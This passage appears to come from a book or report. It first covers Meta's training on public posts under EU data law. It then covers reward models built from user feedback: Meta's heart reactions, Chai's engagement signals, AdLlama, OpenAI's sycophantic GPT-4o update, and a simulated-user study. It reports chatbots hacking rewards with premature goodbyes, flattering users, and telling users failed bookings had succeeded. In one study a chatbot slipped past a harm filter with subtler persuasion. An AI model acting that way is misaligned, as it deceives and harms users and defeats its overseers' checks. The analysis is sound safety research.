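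The risk to Peter from this one post is small, because Meta's software may remove his name and a model is unlikely to repeat a sentence that it saw only once. But if one public post in 10,000 revealed something about another person's health, a billion posts would include 100,000 like that, and a filter that caught 99% of them would still miss 1,000. So Meta has a decent case for using Jana's data and a much weaker one for using Peter's, but no reliable way to tell the two kinds of data apart.

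### The Cologne ruling

Verbraucherzentrale NRW sent Meta a warning letter on April 30, 2025 and applied for an injunction on May 12, according to heise online's *Urgent decision*. The Higher Regional Court of Cologne heard the case on May 22, the day after the Irish statement, and refused the injunction on May 23.

The court held that the planned training complied with the GDPR, according to BDK Advokati's *German court takes pragmatic approach to GDPR*. It found Meta's purpose legitimate. It also found the processing necessary, because training takes large amounts of data, which Meta could not fully anonymise, and no less intrusive method would work as well. In balancing the interests involved, the court gave weight to the posts already being public, Meta's removal of direct identifiers such as names and email addresses, and the ways of opting out. The judges recognised that the data would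 include sensitive facts and information about minors and other people, but they thought Meta's safeguards reduced the intrusion enough.

Pesch objects most strongly to how the court handled sensitive data. The judges decided that the purpose of the stricter rules did not require applying them here, and she sees no basis for this in the GDPR. She also points out that the judgment never mentions Llama, the family of general-purpose models that Meta was training. This omission is serious because the risk to someone like Peter depends on what people can do with the finished model. A model that only transcribes voice messages, for example, would give strangers little chance to ask about him.

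The consumer group also relied on the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that stops the largest platforms from combining personal data across their services. Putting Facebook and Instagram posts into one training set looks like combining them. The court read the ban as covering only the deliberate linking of data about the same user. Pesch replies that the law is meant to stop dominant companies from using their large stores of data to keep competitors out, and that training a model can have that effect without linking anyone's accounts.

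She also reports that the judges leaned against dismissal at the hearing and changed their minds overnight. This account relies on two unnamed people who attended, one of them on the consumer group's side, so it deserves some caution. Her criticisms of the written judgment don't depend on it. The law firm Freshfields (2025), by contrast, called the dismissal convincing.

### After the ruling

Hamburg's regulator, which oversees Meta's German office, had told the court that it would start an urgent procedure to stop the training in Germany. The regulator dropped this plan on May 27 to keep the European position consistent, and Meta began training the same day. In August 2025 another German court, in Schleswig-Holstein, dismissed an application by the Dutch foundation SOMI. The court said SOMI had known of Meta's plans since April and had waited too long for the matter to count as urgent. It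 didn't rule on whether the training was lawful.

Both cases were emergency proceedings, which judges review only quickly. Nobody can appeal the Cologne decision, but it doesn't prevent a full case, as noyb's *Meta AI* (2025) stressed on the day of the decision. The consumer group said then that it would consider bringing one. The Irish regulator also kept the question open by requiring Meta to report in October 2025 on how well the safeguards were working.

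A ruling on a different use of the same data may help opponents of Meta's AI training. On December 9, 2026, the General Court of the European Union rejected Meta's challenge to a ban on using Facebook and Instagram data for behavioural advertising on the basis of contract or legitimate interest. The court found that Meta had failed to show that less intrusive means would not serve its interests, and that users could not reasonably have expected this use of their data without their consent (*Targeted advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, 2026). Critics can make both arguments about AI training. Meta can reply that advertising builds a profile of each person to influence that person, while training uses the posts to learn about language in general. That difference is real, but it has more bearing on how Meta's interests weigh against users' rights than on whether less intrusive means would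 be enough.

In October 2026 Meta changed its terms for business accounts so that it could train on content from websites connected to those accounts. After a backlash, it removed the word "train" and limited the uses to advertising and business products, according to Cole (2026) in *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object*. British and EU users could still object to Meta's use of their information for AI, but Cole did not see the option when browsing from the United States.

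### Why objecting later does little

As with deleted Reddit posts, removing Jana's post from Meta's database wouldn't change a model already trained on it. The post slightly changed a huge number of the model's parameters, as did millions of other posts, and nobody can work out afterwards how much of each parameter's value is due to hers. According to heise online's *Meta is allowed to use your public data*, this is why objecting helps only to a limited extent.

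An objection keeps a person's own posts out of later training runs. This has some value because companies often replace their models, but it has less if the company builds the new model by further training the old one, or trains it on text the old one generated.

Retraining a model from scratch without a post is the only method certain to remove the post's influence. Retraining a large model costs millions of dollars, so no company will do it for a single request, but a company can collect requests and leave all of those posts out of the training data for its next model.

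A developer can also prepare for deletions by splitting the data into, say, 20 parts and training a separate model on each. Removing one post then means retraining only the model that used it, which takes about a twentieth of the computation. This works well for simple prediction tasks but poorly for language models, because much of their ability comes from training on all the data together, and 20 weaker models combined don't perform as well as one strong model.

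Other methods, known as machine unlearning, try to adjust the finished model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on the text. The developer might train it to give Jana's sentence a lower probability, for example. This can stop a model from reproducing a known passage, but the developer has to know what to remove, and the model may still produce the same fact in different words. Training the model against one text can also damage its performance on related subjects. It is hard to prove that the information is gone. Researchers have recovered supposedly removed material by training a model a little more on related text, or just by storing its parameters less precisely.

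A filter on the output is the cheapest option. It can block answers about Peter Brandt without changing the model, so it protects him only where Meta runs the model. Meta has let people download its Llama models and run them on their own computers, and it can't add a filter to those copies or recall them.

### X and LinkedIn

Meta told the regulator before it began training, but many X users learned only from a viral post in July 2024 that xAI was training Grok on their posts by default. The Irish regulator took X to court the following month, and X agreed to stop using EU users' posts that it had collected between May 7 and August 1, 2024. In April 2025 the regulator opened a formal inquiry into whether X had lawfully used Europeans' public posts to train Grok. The legal question is much the same as in Meta's case, but X had already done some of the training, so any remedy would be limited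 by how far the posts' influence can be removed from a trained model.

Pesch notes that LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, reportedly trained on members' data before updating its privacy policy. It excluded European members at first. Under terms that took effect on November 3, 2025, it began training on the profiles and public posts of European members who hadn't switched the setting off. It doesn't use their private messages. Like Meta, LinkedIn relies on legitimate interest as its legal basis. People write LinkedIn profiles for strangers to read, which helps the company argue that members could reasonably expect this use. But a career history can identify someone even without a name, so masking identities is harder than it is for casual posts.

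### A proposal to write it into law

The EU has not yet changed the law on training AI with personal data. The data protection part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to its digital laws, is still a proposal, although the part that postpones deadlines in the AI Act has been in force since July 2026.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a new GDPR article, 88c, on when developers can rely on legitimate interest for AI. The European Data Protection Board and the EU's own data protection supervisor saw no need for it, according to slides titled *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*. In April 2026 the member states opposed it too, and Agence Europe ran the headline *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. But on October 21 the Council, which represents the member states, adopted a negotiating position with a similar article, now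 numbered 88bis.

Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* ("More AI training, less data protection") that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027. Ströbele Romero (2026) describes the Parliament's political camps as still far apart in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*.

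Readers of the Council's text disagree about how much it would change. noyb's *AI* (2026) calls it "digital expropriation" and says that companies' interests would automatically count as outweighing people's rights, including those of people who were never customers. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, reads it as confirming what developers already do, with the balancing test intact. Cornelißen's reading seems closer to the wording, since the article refers back to the existing provision on legitimate interest, which includes that test. But noyb is right that the safeguards mostly repeat existing duties.

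The right to object may even be weaker in the Council of the EU's text than in the Commission's version. A Council paper describes the right in the Commission's version as "unconditional". The Council's text instead refers to the GDPR's ordinary right, under which people object on grounds relating to their own situation and a company can refuse if it has compelling reasons. Meta already asks people on its form why they object, although the users Cole mentions had their objections approved.

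The Council's version would replace the argument over the Cologne ruling with a specific rule for sensitive data. Developers could not collect such data deliberately, but some could remain in the training set by accident. Peter would still depend on Meta to find Jana's post about him. If it did, Meta would have to delete the post or, if that was technically impossible, keep the information out of the model's answers and away from third parties.

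## Meta AI's heart reactions as a reward

Users of Meta AI, Meta's general chatbot, can press and hold an answer to add a heart. They do this for only about one answer in a thousand, but the chatbot has so many users that the hearts still add up to a lot of data. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to predict these hearts, used that model's predictions as a reward for Meta's Llama 3, and tested the results on live users.

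### Why Meta chose hearts

The researchers wanted a signal that was plentiful, clearly positive or negative, and related to users' long-term satisfaction. They compared how often new users gave hearts, thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs on their first day with whether those users were still active on days 8 to 14. Hearts had the strongest positive link. Users whose share of answers with a heart was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active. The same difference in thumbs-ups, the signal that OpenAI added to ChatGPT's rewards in April 2025, was associated with 5% higher odds. For thumbs-downs, it was associated with 7% lower odds.

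An 8% rise in the odds is small. If 40 out of 100 people would otherwise have stayed, about 42 would stay. A 10-point difference is also enormous when the average answer has a 0.1% chance of getting a heart.

The link between hearts and retention also doesn't show that earning more hearts would make more people come back. The analysis adjusted for how much people used the chatbot on their first day, but people who like the idea of a friendly chatbot may both give more hearts and return more often, whatever it writes. The later experiment could have tested this, but Han and colleagues report no retention figures from it.

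### Predicting a heart

To build the reward model, the researchers trained a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters to predict whether an answer would get a heart. They used a million examples, each containing up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest message, the chatbot's answer, and a label for whether that answer got a heart. A random sample of that size would have contained only about 1,000 hearts, so they oversampled answers with hearts until these made up 10% of the examples.

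Oversampling inflates the predictions, because the model learns that hearts are about a hundred times as common as they are. More precisely, it multiplies the odds of a heart by about 111:

(0.1 / 0.9) / (0.001 / 0.999) ≈ 111

An answer with a true 0.1% chance of a heart would get a prediction of about 10%, and one with a true 0.2% chance would get about 18%. Both predictions are far too high, but the second answer still ranks above the first. That ranking is enough for a training method that samples several answers from the model and favours the one with the highest score.

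The model scored an answer with a heart above one without 85% of the time, in pairs taken from conversations later than its training data. But the two answers in each pair came from different conversations, so the model could do well partly by recognising the kinds of chat in which people give hearts, such as companionship or help with personal writing. To be useful as a reward, it has to compare different answers to the same message.

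Han and colleagues tested whether this was feasible using a public set of paired answers from Anthropic. They randomly discarded one answer from each pair and trained a model to label the remaining ones as good or bad. It was only 3% less accurate at ranking pairs than a model trained on the complete pairs. This is encouraging, but hearts are harder to learn from because the conversation gives a strong clue to the label, which the questions in the Anthropic data did not. Nie and colleagues, who trained similar predictors for Meta's character chatbots, found that theirs relied too heavily on the mood of earlier messages and too little on the last answer.

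### Three versions of the chatbot

The researchers trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. All three used rewards for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3), both based on annotators' comparisons. The versions differed in the weight on predicted hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each reward model scored answers to its own set of prompts. The chatbot wrote four answers at a time and learned from the best one, with a KL penalty to keep it close to the starting model.

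Meta then assigned users at random to one of the versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million answers | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on adversarial prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

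Heart rates rose by 9.7% and 28%. The 28% increase means 280 more hearts per million answers, with more than 998,000 still getting none. The paper's 95% confidence interval for that increase is 187 to 374 extra hearts per million, so the effect is very unlikely to be chance. The interval for the 9.7% increase is 7 to 187. Both intervals treat every prompt as independent, but a single user can give a dozen hearts, so the real uncertainty is larger and the evidence for the 9.7% increase is weak.

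The paper reports that the helpfulness score fell by 4% for the 0.1 version and 16% for the 0.3 version. These percentages are hard to interpret because only differences between Bradley–Terry scores are meaningful. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the 0.3 version's gap of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer the original version's answer about 56% of the time. For the 0.1 version, the figure is about 52%. These estimates are rough because they use average scores, but they suggest a modest loss.

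Hearts don't represent users very well, which weakens the case for discounting the annotators' opinion if users prefer the new version. Han and colleagues make a similar case for user feedback in general, arguing that trained annotators don't represent the people who use a chatbot. But when someone gets a working spreadsheet formula and closes the app, the heart model counts the answer as a failure, even though that behavior is useful evidence that the answer was good.

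The largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The answers became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while their length hardly changed. People who wanted practical help, such as a spreadsheet formula, also got a model whose personality had been shaped partly by what pleases people in emotional conversations.

### Saying goodbye too early

The 0.3 version also began ending conversations for no reason. In one example, the user types gibberish and the chatbot says goodbye in one reply after another.

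People tend to give hearts at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to get one. The reward model learned this association but not the reason for it. A pleasant conversation can lead to both a goodbye and a heart, but saying goodbye at the start doesn't make the conversation pleasant.

Part of the repetition may come from the chatbot imitating itself, since a chatbot that has just said "bye" is continuing a conversation that contains a "bye". Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text their reward model scored so that it couldn't reward them, but the chatbot's average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They concluded that models copy and amplify the style of earlier messages.

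Still, the goodbyes probably explain little of the 28% increase in hearts. The share of answers containing "bye" rose by about 2 percentage points, or 21,000 answers per million. If each of those answers had a 0.2% chance of getting a heart instead of 0.1%, they would add only about 21 of the 280 extra hearts per million answers. Most of the rest presumably came from the warmer tone, or from farewells that used other words.

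Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only in the 0.3 version, but the 0.1 version seems to show it too. Its use of "bye" nearly tripled, and when one user said hello, it replied that it was nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. In one comparison, a user says they are unhappy. The original version asks what is on their mind, while the 0.1 version offers a list of resources. Neither answer is absurd, but a chatbot that consistently gives the second kind finds out less about what the user needs.

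The researchers suggest counting predicted hearts only when an answer also has a high helpfulness score. A goodbye would then earn a reward when the user is leaving, but not in reply to "hello".

The heart model was also poor at telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones, and none of the three rewards was specifically for accuracy. It gave low scores to proper refusals too, because people rarely react to a refusal with a heart. Filtering the training data for safety barely helped, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward. As the table shows, violations still rose by more than a percentage point.

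### What the 0.95 correlation establishes

Before using the heart model as a reward, the researchers checked whether it could predict the results of past A/B tests. They had ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none trained directly to get heart reactions, answer the same 10,000 prompts. The versions' average predicted scores had a correlation of 0.95 (out of a maximum of 1) with the changes in the rate of heart reactions that Meta had seen in live tests.

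This is good evidence that Meta can estimate before a release whether an ordinary new version will get more or fewer hearts, so it can avoid trying bad versions on users. With a sample of only ten versions, a standard calculation gives a range of about 0.80 to 0.99 for the true correlation, but even 0.80 would be useful. The result concerns averages over thousands of prompts, so the model could be much less reliable about any single answer.

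None of the ten versions had trained against the heart model's predictions, so their results don't show whether the predictions would stay accurate under such training. The three versions in the experiment provide a small test. Their predicted scores rose by 18% and 33%, while the actual increases were 9.7% and 28%. Both predictions were too high, as one would expect, but within the margin of error. The heart model still predicted hearts reasonably well with this amount of training against it.

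So the main problem was with the hearts themselves, and a better predictor wouldn't solve it. Even a perfect one would score a warm but wrong answer that people love above a correct one that they read and forget. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their model mainly captures positive tone. If the ten versions differed mostly in how cheerful they were, a model that measured only cheerfulness could have produced the same correlation. The researchers advise using their model for release decisions only alongside checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

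Nie and colleagues dropped their own "love" predictor for the character chatbots. They kept only the predictors for thumbs-ups and for whether the user continues chatting, which they found more reliable.

### Chai: rewarding conversations that continue

Two years earlier, Chai Research had used a more common kind of signal. The company runs an app where people chat with characters that play friends, mentors or fictional figures. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) based the reward on two things people do anyway, continuing a conversation and pressing a button to get a different reply.

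These signals are far more plentiful than hearts. Chai Research reported on its blog that its traffic was over 70 million replies a day and that users asked for a new version of about 20% of them. That is about 14 million retries a day, in addition to 2.1 million user edits and 700,000 star ratings.

The chatbot was GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, further trained on novels because ordinary dialogue data had made it bland. A small reward model was trained to predict whether a reply would keep the user engaged. For each turn, the chatbot wrote four candidate replies and the app showed the one with the highest score. This selection did not change the chatbot itself, which limits what can go wrong, since the reward model can only choose among replies the chatbot would have written anyway.

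Chai compared three reward models with no reward model over 30 days, using new users for each:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The increases are relative, so if 10% of users would normally still be active on day 30, a 30% increase makes it 13%. The retention figures are uncertain by about 4.5 points either way, so the second and third rows may not really differ.

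Chai's main goal was retention, but measuring that takes a month, so it used conversation length as a faster substitute. In this test, however, choosing by length would have picked the reward model that did least for retention. According to the paper's abstract, conversations up to 70% longer translated into the 30% gain in retention, but in the test that produced that gain, conversations were only 16.8% longer.

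Star ratings worked less well. Users gave 84% of rated replies the maximum of four stars, and a reward model that predicted four-star ratings had no clear effect on conversation length. A model that predicted ratings of at least three stars lengthened conversations by about 10%, which suggests that avoiding bad replies mattered more than finding excellent ones.

*Blending Is All You Need* (2024), a later paper from Chai, concedes that retention may not match what the researchers care about, and adds the average time each visitor spends as another measure. It's not obvious that this is any closer, because an hour counts the same whether the visitor is enjoying a story or is lonely and can't put the phone down.

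Chai has since moved on from filtering replies. Chai Research's *AI Post Training* describes reinforcement learning on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, using ten times as much computing power as before. This training changes the chatbot itself, which removes the protection that a fixed chatbot provided.

### AdLlama: rewarding clicks on ads

Meta has also trained a model, AdLlama, on how people responded to past ads. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the model. Meta built it for an Ads Manager feature that suggests new versions of an advertiser's text, and the advertiser can run up to five versions at once. AdLlama is separate from Meta's use of AI chats to personalise advertising.

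Advertisers had long been testing several texts with the same picture and target audience. The researchers turned these tests into about 7 million pairs of texts, each labelled with the text that a larger share of viewers had clicked on. This avoids much of the trouble with hearts, because the two ads in a pair differ only in their text. The comparison isn't perfect, since Meta's software shows the better-performing text more often and may show the two texts to somewhat different people.

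The reward model picked the more successful text only 57% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Noisy labels probably explain much of this low accuracy. Each text had at least 2,000 views. If two texts had true click rates of 3.0% and 3.2% and were each viewed 2,000 times, the better one would get more clicks only about 64% of the time, so even a perfect model would often be scored as wrong on such pairs.

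Jiang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, with a KL penalty and, because the model tended to write too much, a length penalty. When they trained it for too long, the score kept rising but the ads became repetitive or irrelevant. They chose an earlier version using a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small number of human judgements.

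In early 2024, Meta tested AdLlama for ten weeks on 34,849 American advertisers. About half got AdLlama and the rest got a model trained only to imitate good ads. The share of views that led to a click was 6.7% higher with AdLlama, at roughly 3.3% compared with 3.1%. The 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from just under 1% to about 13%, so the gain is probably real but its size is uncertain.

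Some of the increase in click rate may not come from better wording. Advertisers with access to AdLlama created 18.5% more versions of their ads, presumably because they liked its suggestions more. Extra versions give Meta's software more to choose from, which could raise the click rate even if the average text were no better. This makes little difference to advertisers, but it makes it harder to tell how well the reward worked.

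The advertiser also reads each suggestion and can reject or edit it, whereas nobody asked Meta AI's users before the chatbot's tone changed. That check protects the advertiser's interests better than the reader's. A click on an exaggerated ad still counts as a success for the reward model, even if the reader leaves disappointed. Jiang and colleagues note that purchases are closer to what advertisers want but too rare to train on reliably. They report no measure of whether the ads became less accurate, which would be worth knowing because El and Zou's models misrepresented products slightly more often after training to win over simulated customers.

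## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: thumbs-up data and flattery

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users. One user jokingly proposed opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". OpenAI had trained the new version partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it later concluded that those ratings had probably made the flattery worse.

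OpenAI published two accounts of what happened. The shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on May 2 with a timeline and a more complicated explanation.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions that the model receives with every conversation. This was quick because it did not change the model's parameters, but it only reduced the problem. On Monday, April 28, OpenAI began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

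### How a small reward can change the winner

OpenAI trains its chatbots with several rewards at once, including rewards for being correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also brought in more recent data and changed how ChatGPT used its memory of a user. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its "primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy. It hasn't published what that primary reward measures or how much weight each reward had.

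In an invented example of how this could work, someone asks ChatGPT about their plan to put their savings into a cafe. A candid answer says the rent is higher than the expected sales, and a flattering one calls the plan inspired. The candid answer scores slightly higher on the primary reward, but the flattering one scores much higher on the thumbs reward.

| | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
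| Primary reward | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Thumbs reward | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Total with 10% weight on thumbs | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Total with 20% weight on thumbs | 0.62 | 0.64 |

With a 20% weight on the thumbs reward, the flattering answer wins with a total of 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.64. The ranking flips at a weight of about 17%. The thumbs reward has this much influence because its scores for the two answers are 0.50 apart, while the primary scores are only 0.10 apart. A small weight can therefore decide the result when the other reward scores the answers similarly.

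Testing each change separately might also miss the problem, because two changes can reverse the ranking together when neither would alone. In the same example, suppose OpenAI keeps the weight on thumbs at 10%, and another change raises the flattering answer's primary score to 0.66. The candid answer still wins by 0.70 to 0.66 without the thumbs reward, but the flattering answer wins by about 0.67 to 0.66 when that reward is included.

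Over many rounds of training, reinforcement learning can turn such a small advantage into a noticeable change in personality, as it did when Meta rewarded responses predicted to receive heart reactions.

### How much of the flattery came from the thumbs?

OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment". It wrote that each change had looked beneficial individually but may have contributed to the sycophancy when combined with the others. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that this happened broadly. To isolate the effect of the ratings, OpenAI would have had to train the same update without the thumbs reward and compare the two, which it does not report doing in either account.

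Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, are more definite. For this investigation, the New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The reporters write that teams at the company examined the update and found that the problem came from giving too much weight to exchanges that users liked. This agrees with OpenAI's short account, but it probably describes the same internal review, so I wouldn't count it as independent confirmation.

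The trouble started before the new reward was introduced, which is the best reason to doubt that the reward explains everything. In March, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders were already getting emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. After the April incident, Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. One of those was the late March version, known inside the company as GG, which OpenAI restored in the rollback. Going back further would have meant losing improvements in maths, science and coding. The rollback removed the worst of the flattery, but hundreds of millions of people went on using a model that Altman had described as sycophantic.

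### Why testing missed it

Before its release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's automated tests of maths, coding, chat and personality, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could stop a release mostly covered harm by malicious users, whereas flattery mainly harms the person being flattered, who usually has no bad intentions. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but hadn't made that research part of the release process. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

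The A/B tests also looked good, but their method was flawed. OpenAI judges these tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and it had just trained the model to earn better thumbs ratings. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, a more flattering model scores better in both training and the test. The test could therefore show that users liked the update without showing whether they had a good reason to.

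User approval also affected which version OpenAI chose. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers made many versions and narrowed them to a handful using tests of intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, users preferred the answers of a version called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. Choosing the most popular of several versions can favour flattery even if none of them was trained on thumbs ratings, because the versions will differ in how flattering they are.

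OpenAI's expert testers, who chat with each new model to see how it feels, did notice something. OpenAI writes that some of them felt the model was "slightly off", that their concerns were more about tone and style, and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries write in the New York Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and keep them talking, and created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the newspaper's account is right, OpenAI had a more specific warning than it describes.

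OpenAI released the update anyway because the users who had tried it liked it, and it has since called this "the wrong call". I have some sympathy for the decision, since a company that always let a few employees' taste overrule its users would make other mistakes. But the favourable numbers were consistent with the testers' concerns, because a model can be both popular and sycophantic, and OpenAI had no measurement of sycophancy.

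### What a model can learn from simulated users

About five months before the update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a developer trains a chatbot directly on users' ratings. The study used simulated users because letting a chatbot learn to manipulate real ones would be unethical and expensive.

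The researchers started with an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 that had already had safety training. In each round, the chatbot talked to users simulated by another language model, which also produced the ratings. The researchers then trained the chatbot on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, using Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, a method that suits thumbs data because it learns from single answers marked good or bad. The next round used the updated chatbot.

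| Type of conversation | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Supporting a harmful habit the user wanted to indulge | To encourage it |
| Booking a trip | Not mentioning that the booking had failed | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice about a risky choice | The user making the harmful choice and enjoying it at first | To leave out the drawbacks |
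| Political questions | Agreeing with the user | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. Tests on Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, gave similar results.

At first every simulated user could be won over in these ways. That is unrealistic for the therapy chats, since many people would rather hear that they are about to make a mistake, so the researchers made only some users susceptible. Each user had a short background description, which made the susceptible ones sound gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group and to give everyone else sensible advice. The same thing happened when the descriptions differed in other ways and didn't say who was gullible.

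In 1,000 conversations, 20 would be with susceptible users. A chatbot that encouraged everyone's bad habits would please those 20 and annoy the other 980, while one that gave everyone good advice would please only the 980. Training therefore favors a chatbot that can tell the two groups apart and give each what it rewards, because that chatbot gets the highest score. A developer who then read 100 random conversations would expect to find only two with susceptible users.

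Training on paid annotators' ratings mostly avoids this risk. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. Users, however, reveal a lot about themselves as they chat.

### Safeguards that helped and safeguards that backfired

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety training data into every round. Even when this made up 75% of the training data, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy chats. But it improved the chatbot's scores on standard tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have thought the problem had shrunk.

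They then had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often helped, though none of the variants they tried was clearly best. In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot learned a subtler way to earn the same good ratings. It discouraged people from travelling, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

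In the therapy and political chats, GPT-4o-mini filtered out most of the bad conversations, but the chatbot still became harmful by learning from borderline ones that passed the filter. In the other two settings, GPT-4o-mini often failed to detect the manipulation.

The researchers also ran published tests for sycophancy and toxic language. The harmful chatbots often scored about the same as before training, and when only 2% of users were susceptible, there was no difference. The sycophancy tests OpenAI plans to add to its release process should therefore catch a model like HH, which flattered people generally, but could easily miss one that flatters only the people most likely to reward it.

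When the researchers asked a trained chatbot to write out its reasoning before answering, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. They call this motivated reasoning, comparing it to how people talk themselves into what they already want to do. But they warn that written reasoning may not show how a model reaches its answer.

The simulation shows what training is likely to do if some users reward harmful advice. It doesn't show how often real users do so, because the researchers built that preference into it. There is no evidence that the April update singled out vulnerable people. The booking result seems to me the most widely applicable, since it doesn't depend on users being gullible. They couldn't see that the booking had failed, and people who hand tasks to AI agents often can't see whether the tasks succeeded.

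### Do people prefer to be flattered?

The best evidence from real people comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, Science, 2026). The researchers first asked 11 leading models, including GPT-4o, for personal advice. The models endorsed what the user had done 49% more often than people did. When Reddit users had judged a poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

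They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own life with a chatbot for eight turns. Half got a chatbot that endorsed their actions, and half got one that disapproved. On seven-point scales, those with the endorsing chatbot felt about one point more in the right and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher, trusted it more and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

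In the other two experiments, people read a single reply to an imagined conflict, and the effects on judgement were larger. The effects did not depend on whether the reply was warm or machine-like, or on whether participants thought a person had written it. In letters to the other party in the conflict, 75% of participants who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsing ones.

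The researchers compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral group, because participants tended to read neutral answers as approval. So some of the difference could come from the critical chatbot making people doubt themselves, not from the flattering one making them overconfident. The real conflicts also had no independent verdict on who was right, and some participants may have had good reason not to apologise. The imagined conflicts don't have this problem, since Reddit's users had already judged the person to be in the wrong.

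Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared the ordinary GPT-5.4-mini with three personas of the same model: an objective one told to put accuracy before agreement, a mildly sycophantic one and a strongly sycophantic one. When a simulated user kept pushing wrong answers on a test of common misconceptions, the objective persona ended up right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary model 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic persona 8.7%.

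Two hundred people then each discussed policy issues, such as a four-day working week, with one of the personas. On a five-point scale, the objective persona averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the ordinary model. But participants didn't rate either sycophantic persona significantly higher than the ordinary model. With about 50 people per persona, the study could have missed a small difference.

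This suggests that users penalise a chatbot for being less agreeable than they are used to, but may not reward it for being more so. The ordinary model was already fairly sycophantic, agreeing with users' stated views between 72% and 80% of the time on three tests, so there may have been little to gain from making it more so. If this holds more widely, thumbs ratings would make sycophancy hard to remove but wouldn't increase it indefinitely. HH did do better with users than its rivals, but it also differed from them in other ways, so its flattery may not have been the reason. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that the objective persona's low ratings may have had more to do with its tone than its accuracy.

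Their evidence of harm is weaker than Cheng and colleagues'. People changed their opinions in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between personas. They lost confidence in their view in 13.9% of discussions with the objective persona and 3.6% with the ordinary model, but the overall difference between personas was not quite significant after correction for multiple tests. In a separate study, 198 people used the personas for feedback on emails they had written, and the finished emails were about equally good whichever persona they used. The evidence may be weaker because there is more for flattery to distort in an argument with a friend than in an email about headphones.

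### What OpenAI changed

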